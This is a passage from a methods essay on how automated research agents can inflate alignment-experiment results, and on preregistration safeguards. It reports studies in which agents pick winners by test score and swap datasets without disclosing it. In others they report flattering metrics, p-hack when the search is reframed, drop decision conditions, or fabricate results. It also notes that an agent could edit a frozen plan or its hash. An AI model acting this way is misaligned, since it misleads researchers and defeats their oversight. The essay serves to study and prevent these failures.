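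Viakhirev and colleagues compared two designs for testing eight ways of prompting one language model on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, with a budget of 64 questions. The best score was 3.09 points too high when they used the same 64 questions for every prompt, and 18.87 points too high when they used a separate set of eight for each. Using eight questions per prompt instead of 64 multiplies the standard error by √8, or about 2.8, which accounts for a large part of the sixfold difference. Much of the rest arises because shared errors cancel out when the prompts are compared on the same questions, and because real differences between the prompts matter more when there is less noise.

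Selection also inflated the best score among eight copies of one small classifier that differed only in their random seed. On 64 shared items, the top-scoring copy scored 0.82 points above its true accuracy, while the true accuracies of all eight lay within 1.1 points of each other. Most of the apparent gain from picking the best seed is therefore luck.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison with a baseline more precise. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.24 points, their difference has a standard error of 3.16 points on separate questions. On shared questions with a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores gives √(5 + 5 − 5) = 2.24 points. A paired analysis still needs to account for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497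 shared questions and found that claims about which model beats which hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

In a real search, the inflation can be small next to the true gain. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that predicts forest types, a general machine-learning task. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the search kept the one with the largest gain on a fixed test set. The final improvement was about 7 points. The gain measured on the test set was too high by 0.43 points when the set had 2,000 items and by 0.15 points when it had 10,000.

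However, the larger test set barely reduced the number of unhelpful changes the loop kept, from 75 with the smaller set to 71 over 30 runs. The loop kept any change that scored even slightly better than the current version, so more data made lucky gains smaller but hardly any rarer. Later changes were also based on earlier results from the same test set, so errors can build up, and controlling them requires a formal method that covers the whole search.

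### Noise and measure bias

The calculations so far treat every difference between an agent's options as luck. But two measures of deception can differ for reasons that no amount of data removes. A simple model separates the two:

reported_*j* = *V* + *b_j* + *e_j*

Here *V* is the true improvement in whatever the team cares about, *b_j* is the amount that measure *j* systematically adds or misses, and *e_j* is the measure's sampling error, which averages to zero over repeated samples.

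The judge is one source of *b_j*. In the earlier examples with the MLCommons judge ensemble, halving a harmful-answer rate of 10% lowered the measured rate by only 2.3 points, so *V* = 5 and *b* = −2.7. A plainer writing style alone lowered the measured rate by 7.1 points, so *V* = 0 and *b* = +7.1.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, draws the same distinction for companies deciding whether to release a product change. A judge that is equally accurate on the old and new versions only rescales the measured effect, but one whose accuracy differs between them can reverse the effect's sign. Adding more tasks reduces sampling noise but not the judge's bias.

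An agent that reports the highest of several results selects for *b_j* and *e_j* together. Suppose it can choose among four measures with biases of −2, 0, +3 and +6 points, and both models answer the same questions, so that the improvement on each measure has a standard error of 2.24 points with 500 items and 0.22 with 50,000. If the four sampling errors are independent, the expected results are:

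| | 500 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent reports the +6 measure | 82% | practically 100% |
| Inflation from measure bias | 5.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Inflation from sampling error | 0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Total inflation | 6.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Total inflation if all four biases were zero | 2.3 points | 0.2 points |

Using a hundred times more data removes nearly all the inflation when the measures differ only by luck, but only 0.3 of 6.3 points when they differ in bias. The part of the inflation due to bias grows, because with less noise the agent picks the most favorable measure every time.

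Repeating the experiment on fresh data is no better at catching this. Suppose the method does nothing, the agent reports the +6 measure, and a second team repeats the experiment with 500 new questions and the same measure. The team should again expect a gain of 6 points, which is 2.7 standard errors, and has about a 77% chance of a significant result. With 50,000 questions, a significant result is practically certain, even though the method does nothing.

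The shared errors that helped before can now do harm. An agent would often compute all four measures from the same answers, so their sampling errors would be correlated. With independent errors, the +6 measure scores higher than the +3 measure 83% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, it does so 98% of the time, because the noise that might have hidden the difference in bias largely cancels out.

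A biased measure can also lead an agent to choose the wrong training method. Suppose method A is truly 2 points better than method B, but the measure is biased towards B by 5 points, perhaps because B's answers are longer. The agent then picks B about 91% of the time with 500 items and practically always with 50,000. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same effect for choosing among versions of an image classifier, where each further label makes the wrong choice more likely once bias reverses the sign of a comparison.

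There is little direct evidence of how large these biases are in alignment work. The best comes from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which breaks down the uncertainty in a safety score from 141 model answers and three judge models. Differences between the judges' average ratings contributed 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular answers another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, which seems to conflict with the large wording effects that Zhang found on HarmBench. But a further 12.4% came from prompt wording that affected the judges differently, and Zhang used only one judge, so could not separate this from the effect of wording alone.

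Messing also shows that this makes error bars misleading. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. That was less often than with 100 comparisons, because the interval kept narrowing around that one judge's estimate.

### Detecting each kind of inflation

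Replication on new data detects a lucky result. If an agent tries 150 methods that are each 50% accurate and reports the best score, 55.9%, the same model should score about 50% on 500 new questions. The team replicating the result has to use the same measure, threshold and model, because otherwise it has a new set of options to choose from.

The only way to detect a measure that flatters the result is to compare it with a different measure of the same goal. DeceptionBench served this purpose in the study by Chen and colleagues. In the four-measure example, comparing the +6 result with the unbiased measure would show a difference of 6 points. With 500 separate questions for each measure, that difference has a standard error of 3.16 points, so the check would find a significant disagreement only about half the time. A larger sample does help here, because it makes the disagreement easier to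 detect.

The second measure needs to have different faults from the first. If both judges overlook answers that are literally true but misleading, both will overstate the improvement and their results will agree. Comparing measures reveals the differences between the biases *b_j* but not their overall level. Biases of −2, 0, +3 and +6 with a true improvement of 5 points produce exactly the same data as biases of 0, 2, 5 and 8 with a true improvement of 3. Averaging all four measures removes the agent's choice and cuts the inflation from 6 points to 1.75, but the biases in a real set of measures may not cancel even that well.

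Estimating the true level requires a reference closer to the goal, such as careful human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to use the judge's error rates to correct its score. If *s* and *f* are again the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the judge flags, the true rate is (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The labels have to cover both models' answers. In the plainer-style example, using each model's own error rates gives the correct 10% for both, but applying the base model's error rates to the treated model gives a harmful-answer rate of −5.6%. That result is obviously wrong because a rate can't be negative, but a smaller change in style would give a believable number that was just as biased.

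Human labels correct the judge's mistakes about each answer, but they can't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong behavior. If the team cares about lying under pressure and the agent measured obedience to instructions to lie, even perfect labels would not reduce the part of *b_j* that comes from this mismatch. The model also doesn't cover an agent that trains against a measure already fixed, since that can increase *b_j* itself.

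## What research agents do when the choice is left to them

A worst-case calculation assumes an agent that takes the most favorable path it can find. Real agents might instead choose out of habit, carelessly, or as a conscientious researcher would. Several groups have observed these choices under controlled conditions. None of the agents was designing an alignment experiment, and most of the tasks came from general machine learning, social science or health research, so the evidence about alignment work is indirect.

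### Two automated systems and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a research task from plan to finished paper. Both ran on models available in 2025, well behind those of late 2026. Luo and colleagues made up a task so that the systems could not recall an answer. The system must train a classifier to predict which rows of colored shapes are acceptable under a hidden rule, such as that the row contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could offer the systems a choice between options that differed in only one way.

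They began with the choice of benchmark. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard but had random five-letter names. In one version of the test, the system also saw the best earlier result on each dataset. Without those results, The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly, and 18.0% of them were easy datasets. With the results in view, the easy share rose to 47.1% and the share of hard ones fell from 18.2% to 9.0%. (Only about a third of its 1,000 research plans named their datasets at all.)

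This is an odd bias toward easy tests. The system wrote its plans before running anything, so it could not have picked datasets on which its own method had done well. An easy dataset gives a high score but leaves little room to beat the earlier result. In the deception experiment, the same habit would steer an agent toward benchmarks on which existing methods already do well, and a reader might conclude that deception is nearly solved.

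Agent Laboratory did not choose datasets by difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, although the order was random each time. Random selection would produce the first four about once in 4,845 tries. Hiding the earlier results barely changed the rate (79.6%). This habit favors no particular result, but it lets whoever writes the list determine which datasets are used.

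Luo and colleagues then checked whether the systems peeked at test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect classifier could score no more than 80% or 70% unless it had seen the wrong labels. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. Several scores still exceeded these limits because the system had cut down the dataset or made up a new one. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its runs. Agent Laboratory scored 71% on a subset where the limit was 70%, and in another run it built its own dataset, which it explained in the log as a way to prototype faster. That is a reasonable thing to do midway through a project, but neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the switch, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. For someone judging an alignment result, this may be the most worrying of the four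 tests, because a reader of the paper has no way to notice that the test data changed.

To test how agents choose a metric, Luo and colleagues invented two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colors, and nothing in the task makes either one better. They then mislabeled some test rows so that one version came out lower than the other. An agent looking for a flattering number would likely report only the higher one.

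Agent Laboratory again mostly followed the order of the list. When the instructions named the shape version first, all 20 runs reported only that version, including the ten in which it was lower. When they named the color version first, 17 of 20 runs reported both. The other three dropped the color version, and all of them were among the ten runs in which the mislabeling had lowered it. That might be selective reporting, but a difference between three out of ten and none out of ten could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

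The AI Scientist v2 reported both versions in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used something else, such as training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system misused metrics deliberately. That seems fair, with two reservations. A simple baseline method gained only 3.4 to 5 points from the better version, so an agent had little to gain by choosing it. And with ten runs per condition, a habit that appears in one run out of ten would be missed about a third of the time. Even if the choice was innocent, a team that asked for one measure of deception and got another still can't compare the result with anything.

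### Choosing the winner by its test score

Luo and colleagues' last test produced the strongest result. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and a language model inside the system picks the one to take further. The researchers collected 20 projects with five versions each, and each project's versions ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. (Validation data is for choosing between versions, and test data is for the final score.) They then reversed only the test scores, so that the worst version had the best test score. A model that chose properly, using validation data, would have made the same choices as before.

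| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version when the scores were in their original order, but chose it 49% of the time when the reversal had given it the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. It grades each version separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once, which may explain some of the difference.

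Versions that do badly in validation and very well on the test are rare outside an experiment like this, so the 49% does not measure how often the system picks a bad method in practice. It does show that the system gives the test score a lot of weight. With ordinary noisy scores, that produces the winner's curse. The designers let the choosing model see test results, which was enough to cause this even if nobody intended it.

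### Opposite beliefs, same data

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Miao and colleagues gave their agents a reason to prefer one answer. Their experiment used four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two short statements of opposing belief, based on real positions in the literature, and gave each statement to 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those working on the same question had the same data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously. Nobody told them to find a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds, and then picked one of its 100 models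 as its finding.

On all four questions, agents with opposite beliefs reported different results. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 teams of human researchers who had analyzed the same survey, the gap between opponents and supporters of immigration was 2.8 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real relationship with welfare support, the gap between the agents shrank to 0.8 points.

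Human studies of this kind usually preserve only the final analysis, but these logs also record the earlier rounds. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap between them then widened round by round as the agents used what they had seen to decide what to try next. It widened again at the end, because the model an agent chose to report was closer to its assigned belief than the average model from its last round. Both this exploration and the final selection contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

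One pair of agents shows how exploration can produce bias without any single bad decision. Both ran a simple regression and got a small negative effect of immigration on welfare support. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took this as evidence. The agent with the pro-immigration belief reasoned that differences between countries were probably distorting the estimate, and planned a model that controls for them. A reviewer would accept either response. But an agent that looks for a confounder only when it dislikes the result will end up with a biased finding, even if every confounder it finds is real. Gelman and Loken use φ(*y*) for analysis choices that depend on the data, and here the agents wrote down their reasoning for those choices.

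The choice that mattered most was how to measure immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended strongly toward negative effects, while models that used the yearly flow of new arrivals tended toward positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used the flow measure were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. In general, the more a choice favored positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it. Miao and colleagues' classifier could predict the direction of a result from a description of the analysis. Given one positive and one negative result, it would rank the positive one higher 92% of the time.

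Peer review did little to expose any of this. A different AI model, GPT-5.4, judged 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) free of major errors. Human experts rated 40 of them, with three experts per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Another agent had already repaired the faulty statistics it found, which helped raise both pass rates, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The larger reason so many analyses passed is that reviewers saw a summary of only the one model that the agent reported. The summary contained no errors, but it omitted the other 99 models.

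Miao and colleagues found that a similar gap remained when they fixed the measure beforehand. They repeated the immigration experiment with every agent estimating the same quantity, the effect of the number of resident immigrants on a combined score for welfare support. This removed the choice of outcome and the choice of immigration measure, which had mattered most. The agents could still choose the statistical method, the countries and years to include, and the control variables, and these choices were enough to produce the gap.

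That result matters to anyone who plans to preregister only a metric. In the deception experiment, a team could fix the metric as the share of false statements under pressure and still leave the agent to choose the judge's prompt, the threshold, the subset of questions and the baseline. Zhang's judge prompts showed how much wording can change a score even when the definition of harm stays the same.

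### Asking for a particular result

Agents in other experiments were harder to influence. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents in 640 sessions with data from four published political-science studies, all of which had found little or no effect. Asher and colleagues varied how they described the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable both under ordinary prompts and when the prompt asked outright for significant results. The agents refused that request, calling it scientific misconduct.

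The agents complied when the request described the same search as a way to report uncertainty. They then worked systematically through alternative models, and their estimates rose most where the original study's design left the most room for choice. So the refusal seems to have depended on how the request described the search, and much less on what the search involved. This matters even if nobody on a safety team would ever ask for p-hacking, because someone could legitimately ask how large an effect might plausibly be. The honest answer to that question is the whole range of results. An agent that reports only the top of the range has done the p-hacking that the direct request asked for.

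In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) compared, in one experiment, the effects of stating a belief about the hypothesis and of explicitly encouraging agents to support it. Their agents, built on four language models, made 4,946 runs on three questions: whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Every agent had to estimate a quantity fixed in advance. Of the five prompt versions, one was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two told the agent to look for supporting results. The stronger of those two openly encouraged a search that amounts to p-hacking.

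Encouraging agents to search had a large effect on their conclusions, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest one. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points on television news and by 66 on programming between the prompt that called it implausible and the one that most strongly encouraged search.

Fixing the quantity did not make the agents agree here either. On television news, the estimated effects still ranged from negative to positive among analyses that passed an audit. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, how they calculated standard errors and which election years they combined.

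Bertran and colleagues' auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run and rejected about a third. The rejection rate was 21% to 23% under the neutral and belief prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two search prompts. Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study saw only a summary. Access to the full record probably helped the auditor, since Luo and colleagues found that logs and code make such problems much easier to detect. The auditor was also there to catch cruder problems than selective analysis. In trial runs, some agents had confidently reported made-up results, and others had repeated the published finding on soccer referees without analyzing the data.

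In a smaller, more encouraging experiment in the same paper, Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a good reason. The estimates clustered around the human team's own, and the details that the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. Specifying the method as well as the quantity can therefore keep agents' estimates close together. But the experiment tested only one specification, and the soccer study is famous enough that the agents may have known roughly what to expect.

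### From the numbers to the verdict

An agent can misinterpret its results even when its analysis is sound. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that separated an agent's choice of method from its choice of verdict. A prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts in favor of the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the statistical analysis stayed the same. The agents left out decision rules rather than loosening them. In the deception experiment, suppose the team counts the method as a success only if deception falls and the model's general ability does not drop. An agent could calculate both, report that deception fell, and never mention the condition on general ability.

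Vaughan gives these figures second-hand in a guide for programmers, so they carry less weight than results from the original experimenters. A related result in the guide is consistent with them. When the agent Codex was given a confirmatory prompt and asked to check published social-science findings, it became more accurate on findings that could be reproduced (from 62.1% to 74.1%) and worse at spotting those that could not (from 90% to 60%). An agent that leans toward "yes" would show this pattern, because it gains accuracy wherever "yes" is the right answer.

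Balani and Panda isolated the verdict more strictly by giving a language model a finished summary of statistics and asking it to explain the results, which left it no analysis to choose. The summaries described a made-up experiment on prompting a model through conflicts of preference, belief and morality, closer in form to an alignment study than one on coffee or immigration. Each summary showed a real effect, an apparent effect that response length explained away, a solid null result or a null result from too small a sample. The model was told to be neutral, to be honest, to criticize as harshly as possible or to search for anything positive. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 responses.

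Telling the model to search for good news rarely led it to overstate results. A judge model found that only five of the 480 responses made a result sound better than it was. But under the harsh instruction, the model wrongly cast doubt on a clear effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none of 30 under the neutral instruction. It raised objections that would sound reasonable in a review, such as the sample size or the use of the same model as judge. To prevent p-hacking, a team might tell its agent to be ruthless, but the agent could then explain away a real safety problem.

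When the model was told to look for positive signs in the small null study, all 30 responses reached a wrong conclusion. Unexpectedly, most of them declared too confidently that there was no effect, when the sample was too small to distinguish a missing effect from an undetected one. None of the 120 responses about the apparent effect were wrong under any instruction, perhaps because the summary showed that response length explained the result. Agents may be much harder to mislead when they are given the results of the decisive check.

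These labels are rough. In the harsh reading of the clear effect, the judge marked 29 responses as reaching the wrong conclusion and all 30 as reaching the right one in the wrong tone, but under Balani and Panda's definitions a response can't be both. The difference between 29 and 0 is too large for this inconsistency to explain, but the smaller differences in their results are less reliable.

Agents can also misdescribe results even after running many analyses. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) had Claude Code reanalyze one of the author's own studies in many different ways. The agent summarized the reanalyses by reporting how often the result was significant. The post calls this figure uninterpretable because the variants are not a random sample of anything. The figure is also easy to inflate. If two of five distinct analyses find an effect,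 an agent that adds 15 minor variations on one of those two can report that 17 of 20 analyses found it.

### Why the findings differ

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief changed agents' results, while Bertran and colleagues found that it had little effect. The amount of searching the agents had to do explains this difference better than whether the quantity being measured was fixed in advance, since the gap between agents with opposite beliefs remained when Miao and colleagues fixed it too. Miao and colleagues required 100 models, told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice, and reminded them of their belief at the start of every round. Bertran and colleagues asked for one analysis and let each agent decide how much to explore. After a single round in Miao and colleagues' study, agents with opposite beliefs also had nearly the same results. The two studies therefore conflict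 less than they seem to, since a belief has little effect on the first analysis an agent thinks of and a growing effect as the agent keeps revising with its earlier results in view.

This is also consistent with the findings of Asher and colleagues, whose agents' behavior stayed stable until a prompt got them to search through many models. Miao and colleagues add that once the search is under way, nobody needs to request a favorable result to get one. They describe their prompts as stating only a belief, which is a little generous. The belief statements also told agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible, which comes close to inviting them to choose among results.

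The studies also measured different things. In Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment, the agents' gap was smaller than the human one in effect size but about nine times larger in statistical strength. It was 5.7 against 0.6 on the *Z* scale, which divides an estimate by its standard error. Comparing only the estimates would miss most of that difference. Bertran and colleagues counted verdicts, and such counts can swing hugely when the estimates are near the line between support and no support, because a small shift moves many of them across it.

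The evidence on whether human researchers' beliefs affect their results is just as divided. Bertran and colleagues cite two large projects in which researchers' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their results. One is the immigration project from which Miao and colleagues take their 42 teams and 2.8-point gap. The answer seems to depend largely on how one sorts the teams and which results one compares.

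Luo and colleagues' systems are a separate case because they had no stated belief and were under no pressure. Most of their choices look arbitrary. The one strong bias came from the system's design, which let the choosing model see the test scores. Newer models may well no longer favor the first items on a list, but using a better model does not help much if it still sees test scores when asked to pick the best candidate.

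### How much carries over to alignment experiments

Selection by test score applies most directly to alignment research, because it depends on how people build the system. Any alignment agent that sees its score after each attempt, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers do, can keep attempts that scored well by chance. Based on Luo and colleagues' result, a system may select by test score even when it has validation scores that would be a better basis for the choice.

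The effect of belief probably carries over to alignment experiments too, though nobody has measured it. An agent asked to find out whether a new method makes a model less deceptive can infer which answer the team hopes for. Miao and colleagues' agents diverged over ten rounds in about 15 minutes, and an alignment agent may work for up to 48 hours.

In other ways, an alignment experiment leaves less room for dispute. On immigration, agents did much of their steering through the choice of which confounders to control for, such as stable differences between countries, and they could always find a reason to add or remove a control variable. If the deception experiment trains two copies of one model identically except for the method, there are few confounders to dispute. Asher and colleagues found that tighter designs allowed less inflation, which suggests that this design would help limit it.

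However, the social-science agents had to use the data they were given, whereas an alignment agent generates its own. If a result is disappointing, the agent can train again with another seed, write new questions or reword the judge's prompt, and describe each step as fixing a problem. This is similar to how the pro-immigration agent suddenly became concerned about confounders. An agent that expects deception to fall may check the judge's grades for mistakes only when the score is bad. The final score would then be too favorable, even if every correction was right.

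A team can measure how far its own agent can be steered. It can save the models' answers from one run of the deception experiment, then have 20 agents grade and analyze them after a brief that says the method works and another 20 after a brief that says it does not. At the price Miao and colleagues paid, the 40 analyses would cost about $67, not counting the judge. Apart from chance, any gap between the two groups comes from the brief. If the groups differ by four points and the claimed improvement is five, the instructions leave too many choices open. Adding rules until the gap closes would show which choices the plan must specify. The test covers only the analysis, not the choices an agent makes while training the models.

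## Writing and freezing the plan before results are seen

A plan has to cover every choice that could change the result. Miao and colleagues' agents still reached different answers after the researchers had fixed only the quantity to estimate. For the deception experiment, the work could go in this order:

1. The team splits its test questions into an exploration set and a confirmation set, and keeps the confirmation set away from the agent.
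2. The agent explores on the first set. It can train pilot models, try judge prompts and read as many answers as it likes.
3. The team chooses one primary measure and writes down why.
4. The team checks that measure on models it knows to be honest and models it knows to lie.
5. The team records every other choice, including the result that would count as failure.
6. The team freezes the plan.
7. The agent trains new models and runs the plan once on the confirmation set.
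8. The team logs every departure from the plan, with the date, the reason and what anyone had seen of the results by then.

Nothing the agent finds in step 2 counts as evidence for the method. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) applies the same rule to a project that AI systems helped run. It labels all activity before the freeze as exploratory and excludes it from the confirmatory results.

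### Choosing the measure and testing it on known cases

The team needs one primary measure because an agent with several can report whichever improved. The agent can report other measures too, as long as none can replace the primary one. The written reason for choosing the primary measure should connect it to the harm that worries the team, so that a reader who disagrees has something specific to dispute. For example, the team might choose to measure lying under pressure because customers will push the model for convenient answers, while hardly anyone will instruct it to lie.

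Researchers should explore before choosing a measure, because small details of it can greatly affect the results. In an experiment from *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a language model played a text adventure on a limited budget. If it stopped early, it had to declare its quest either complete or unreachable. The game ended automatically on success, so every declaration of completion was false. The model made one of these two strong claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder allowed a third answer, that the evidence was still incomplete, the strong claims fell to 7 of 40. The instructions to the model that interpreted the player's answers also changed, so the extra option may not explain the whole drop. Freezing the plan with only the first two answers would have preserved a misleading measure.

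Reading raw answers also exposes plain errors. In one of Bronder's games, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded that the player had halted and marked the quest complete.

A measure can be tested on data where the right answer is already known. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) built two such tests for language models that label text. One estimates what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI wrote, which should be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other compares the calories in two consecutive days of a food diary, and the second day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers also created real effects of known size by resampling the diaries, to check that their method could still find them.

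The deception experiment can copy both ideas. Two copies of the base model that differ only in random seed should get nearly the same score. The team can then replace 10% of an honest model's answers with lies from a model trained to deceive. If the judge catches 85% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the measured rate should rise by 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.01), or 8.4 percentage points. A rise of only 2 points would mean the judge misses most of these lies. The team can also test a model that refuses every question, because a good score for it would show that the measure rewards refusal.

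### A specimen plan

The entries below are invented, but they show how specific a plan needs to be.

| Item | Entry for the deception experiment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The method lowers the share of answers that are deceptive under pressure |
| Primary measure | Share of answers in which the model contradicts what it says without pressure |
| Reason | Customers will press the model for convenient answers |
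| Data | 200 questions for exploration; 500 others for confirmation, all of which count |
| Judge | One dated model version, with its full prompt and 20 borderline examples attached |
| Judge check | On 300 human-labeled answers from pilot models, half from each condition, the judge must catch at least 80% of lies and flag at most 5% of honest answers in each half |
| Threshold | A grade of 5 or more out of 10, where the rubric first describes a clear falsehood; results at 3 and 8 also reported |
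| Baseline | The same model after an equal amount of neutral training |
| Runs and stopping | Five new seeds for each condition; no extra runs, and every completed run counts |
| Averaging | Over questions within a run, then over runs |
| Refusals | Count as honest; if their share rises by more than 5 points, the method does not pass |
| Exclusions | If the judge returns no grade, ask once more, then drop the answer; stop and investigate if more than 2% are dropped |
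| Test | The drop must be among the 12 largest of the 252 possible ways to split the ten runs |
| Success | A drop of at least 5 points that passes the test, with general knowledge down by no more than 1 point |
| Failure | Any other result; "inconclusive" if the 95% interval for the drop still includes 5 points |
| Secondary measure | Obedience to instructions to lie, reported whatever it shows |
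| Pilot history | 14 judge prompts, 3 thresholds and 6 trained models, with all logs kept |

The test row comes from the earlier calculation for ten training runs. If the method has no effect, each of the 252 splits is equally likely to be the real one, so the real drop is among the 12 largest 4.8% of the time.

The threshold in the success row should account for noise in the scores. Suppose scores in the pilots vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points. If the threshold is a 5-point drop, a method that truly lowers deception by 5 points would pass only about half the time, because its measured drop is as likely to be below 5 as above it. One that lowers it by 8 points would pass about 94% of the time. A team that wants to detect a true drop of 5 points should therefore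 set a lower threshold or do more runs.

Defining failure beforehand stops the agent from explaining away a bad result. A separate label for inconclusive results stops it from declaring that there is no effect when the study was too small to find one, as Balani and Panda saw a model do.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro wrote a preregistration template for behavioral experiments in which AI systems are the subjects, and much of it also applies to alignment experiments. Researchers fill in the exact model versions, settings, compute limits and the full wording of every prompt. They give the same detail for any judge model, including what happens when judges disagree. They must also confirm that data collection has not begun.

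For work with agents, the most useful addition to the registered plan is a pilot history, in which the researcher states how many prompts and models they tried before the registered version and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro stresses that trying fifteen prompts is often a legitimate part of design. But the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected pattern, so readers need to know about the earlier ones.

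Some decisions depend on early results, so the template allows plans in stages, provided the researcher writes the rule for the next stage in advance. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher adds 500 more tokens of context if the model answers fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly, and uses harder questions from a reserve set if it answers more than 90% correctly. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), a study of how to check a model's confidence without labeled answers, followed this kind of plan. The researchers registered the data, the candidate settings and the selection criteria before the pilot. Four days later, before seeing any confirmation data, they registered a second part with the final settings, which code had read directly from the pilot's results.

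The template also covers studies that test whether a finding holds under several prompts, models or settings. The researcher lists them all beforehand and reports the results for every one. Vaccaro suggests going further and registering the whole set together with a rule for combining the results, such as pooling them in a statistical model or reporting the worst case.

The rule for combining results matters as much as the set of analysis paths. In the earlier constructed example of three thresholds, harmful answers per 100 fall by 6.7 on average and by 2 at the median, but rise by 2 in the worst case. An agent that registered the three thresholds without a combining rule could still pick its conclusion after seeing the results. If the rule requires a significant improvement on every path, the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% however many paths there are, but real improvements become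 harder to confirm. A median is less strict, and the team can calculate its false-positive rate by shuffling labels.

### Enforcing the freeze with software

A written promise to follow a plan is weak protection when an agent can edit the file that contains the plan. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, built the freeze into the tool that ran the experiment. In the study, one model writes tests for a program, and another writes more tests to catch planted bugs that the first set missed. Otterson put the hypotheses, conditions, statistical test and success criteria in a protocol file and stored it in a version-control system, which keeps every saved version. The command that starts a run compares the protocol file with the latest saved version and doesn't start the run if even one byte differs.

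After the freeze, Otterson's rules barred anyone from repeating a valid run to get a better result. Each departure from the plan went into an append-only log. After one run had failed four times, Otterson wrote down that its result would count as missing data if a fifth attempt failed. The fifth attempt failed, and the paper reports the result as missing.

Anyone with permission to save a new version can get around the lock by changing the plan and saving it before running the experiment. The history would show the edit, but the tool would not stop it. Otterson made ten numbered amendments this way, as well as one to the prompts, and logged them all. An agent with the same permission could make changes without logging them. It is therefore safer to keep the plan, or at least its hash, where the agent cannot edit it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character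 of the file gives a different code. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses software that recalculates the plan's hash at every change and compares it with a value in the plan's own header. This catches accidental edits, but an agent that can edit the header can update the value too.

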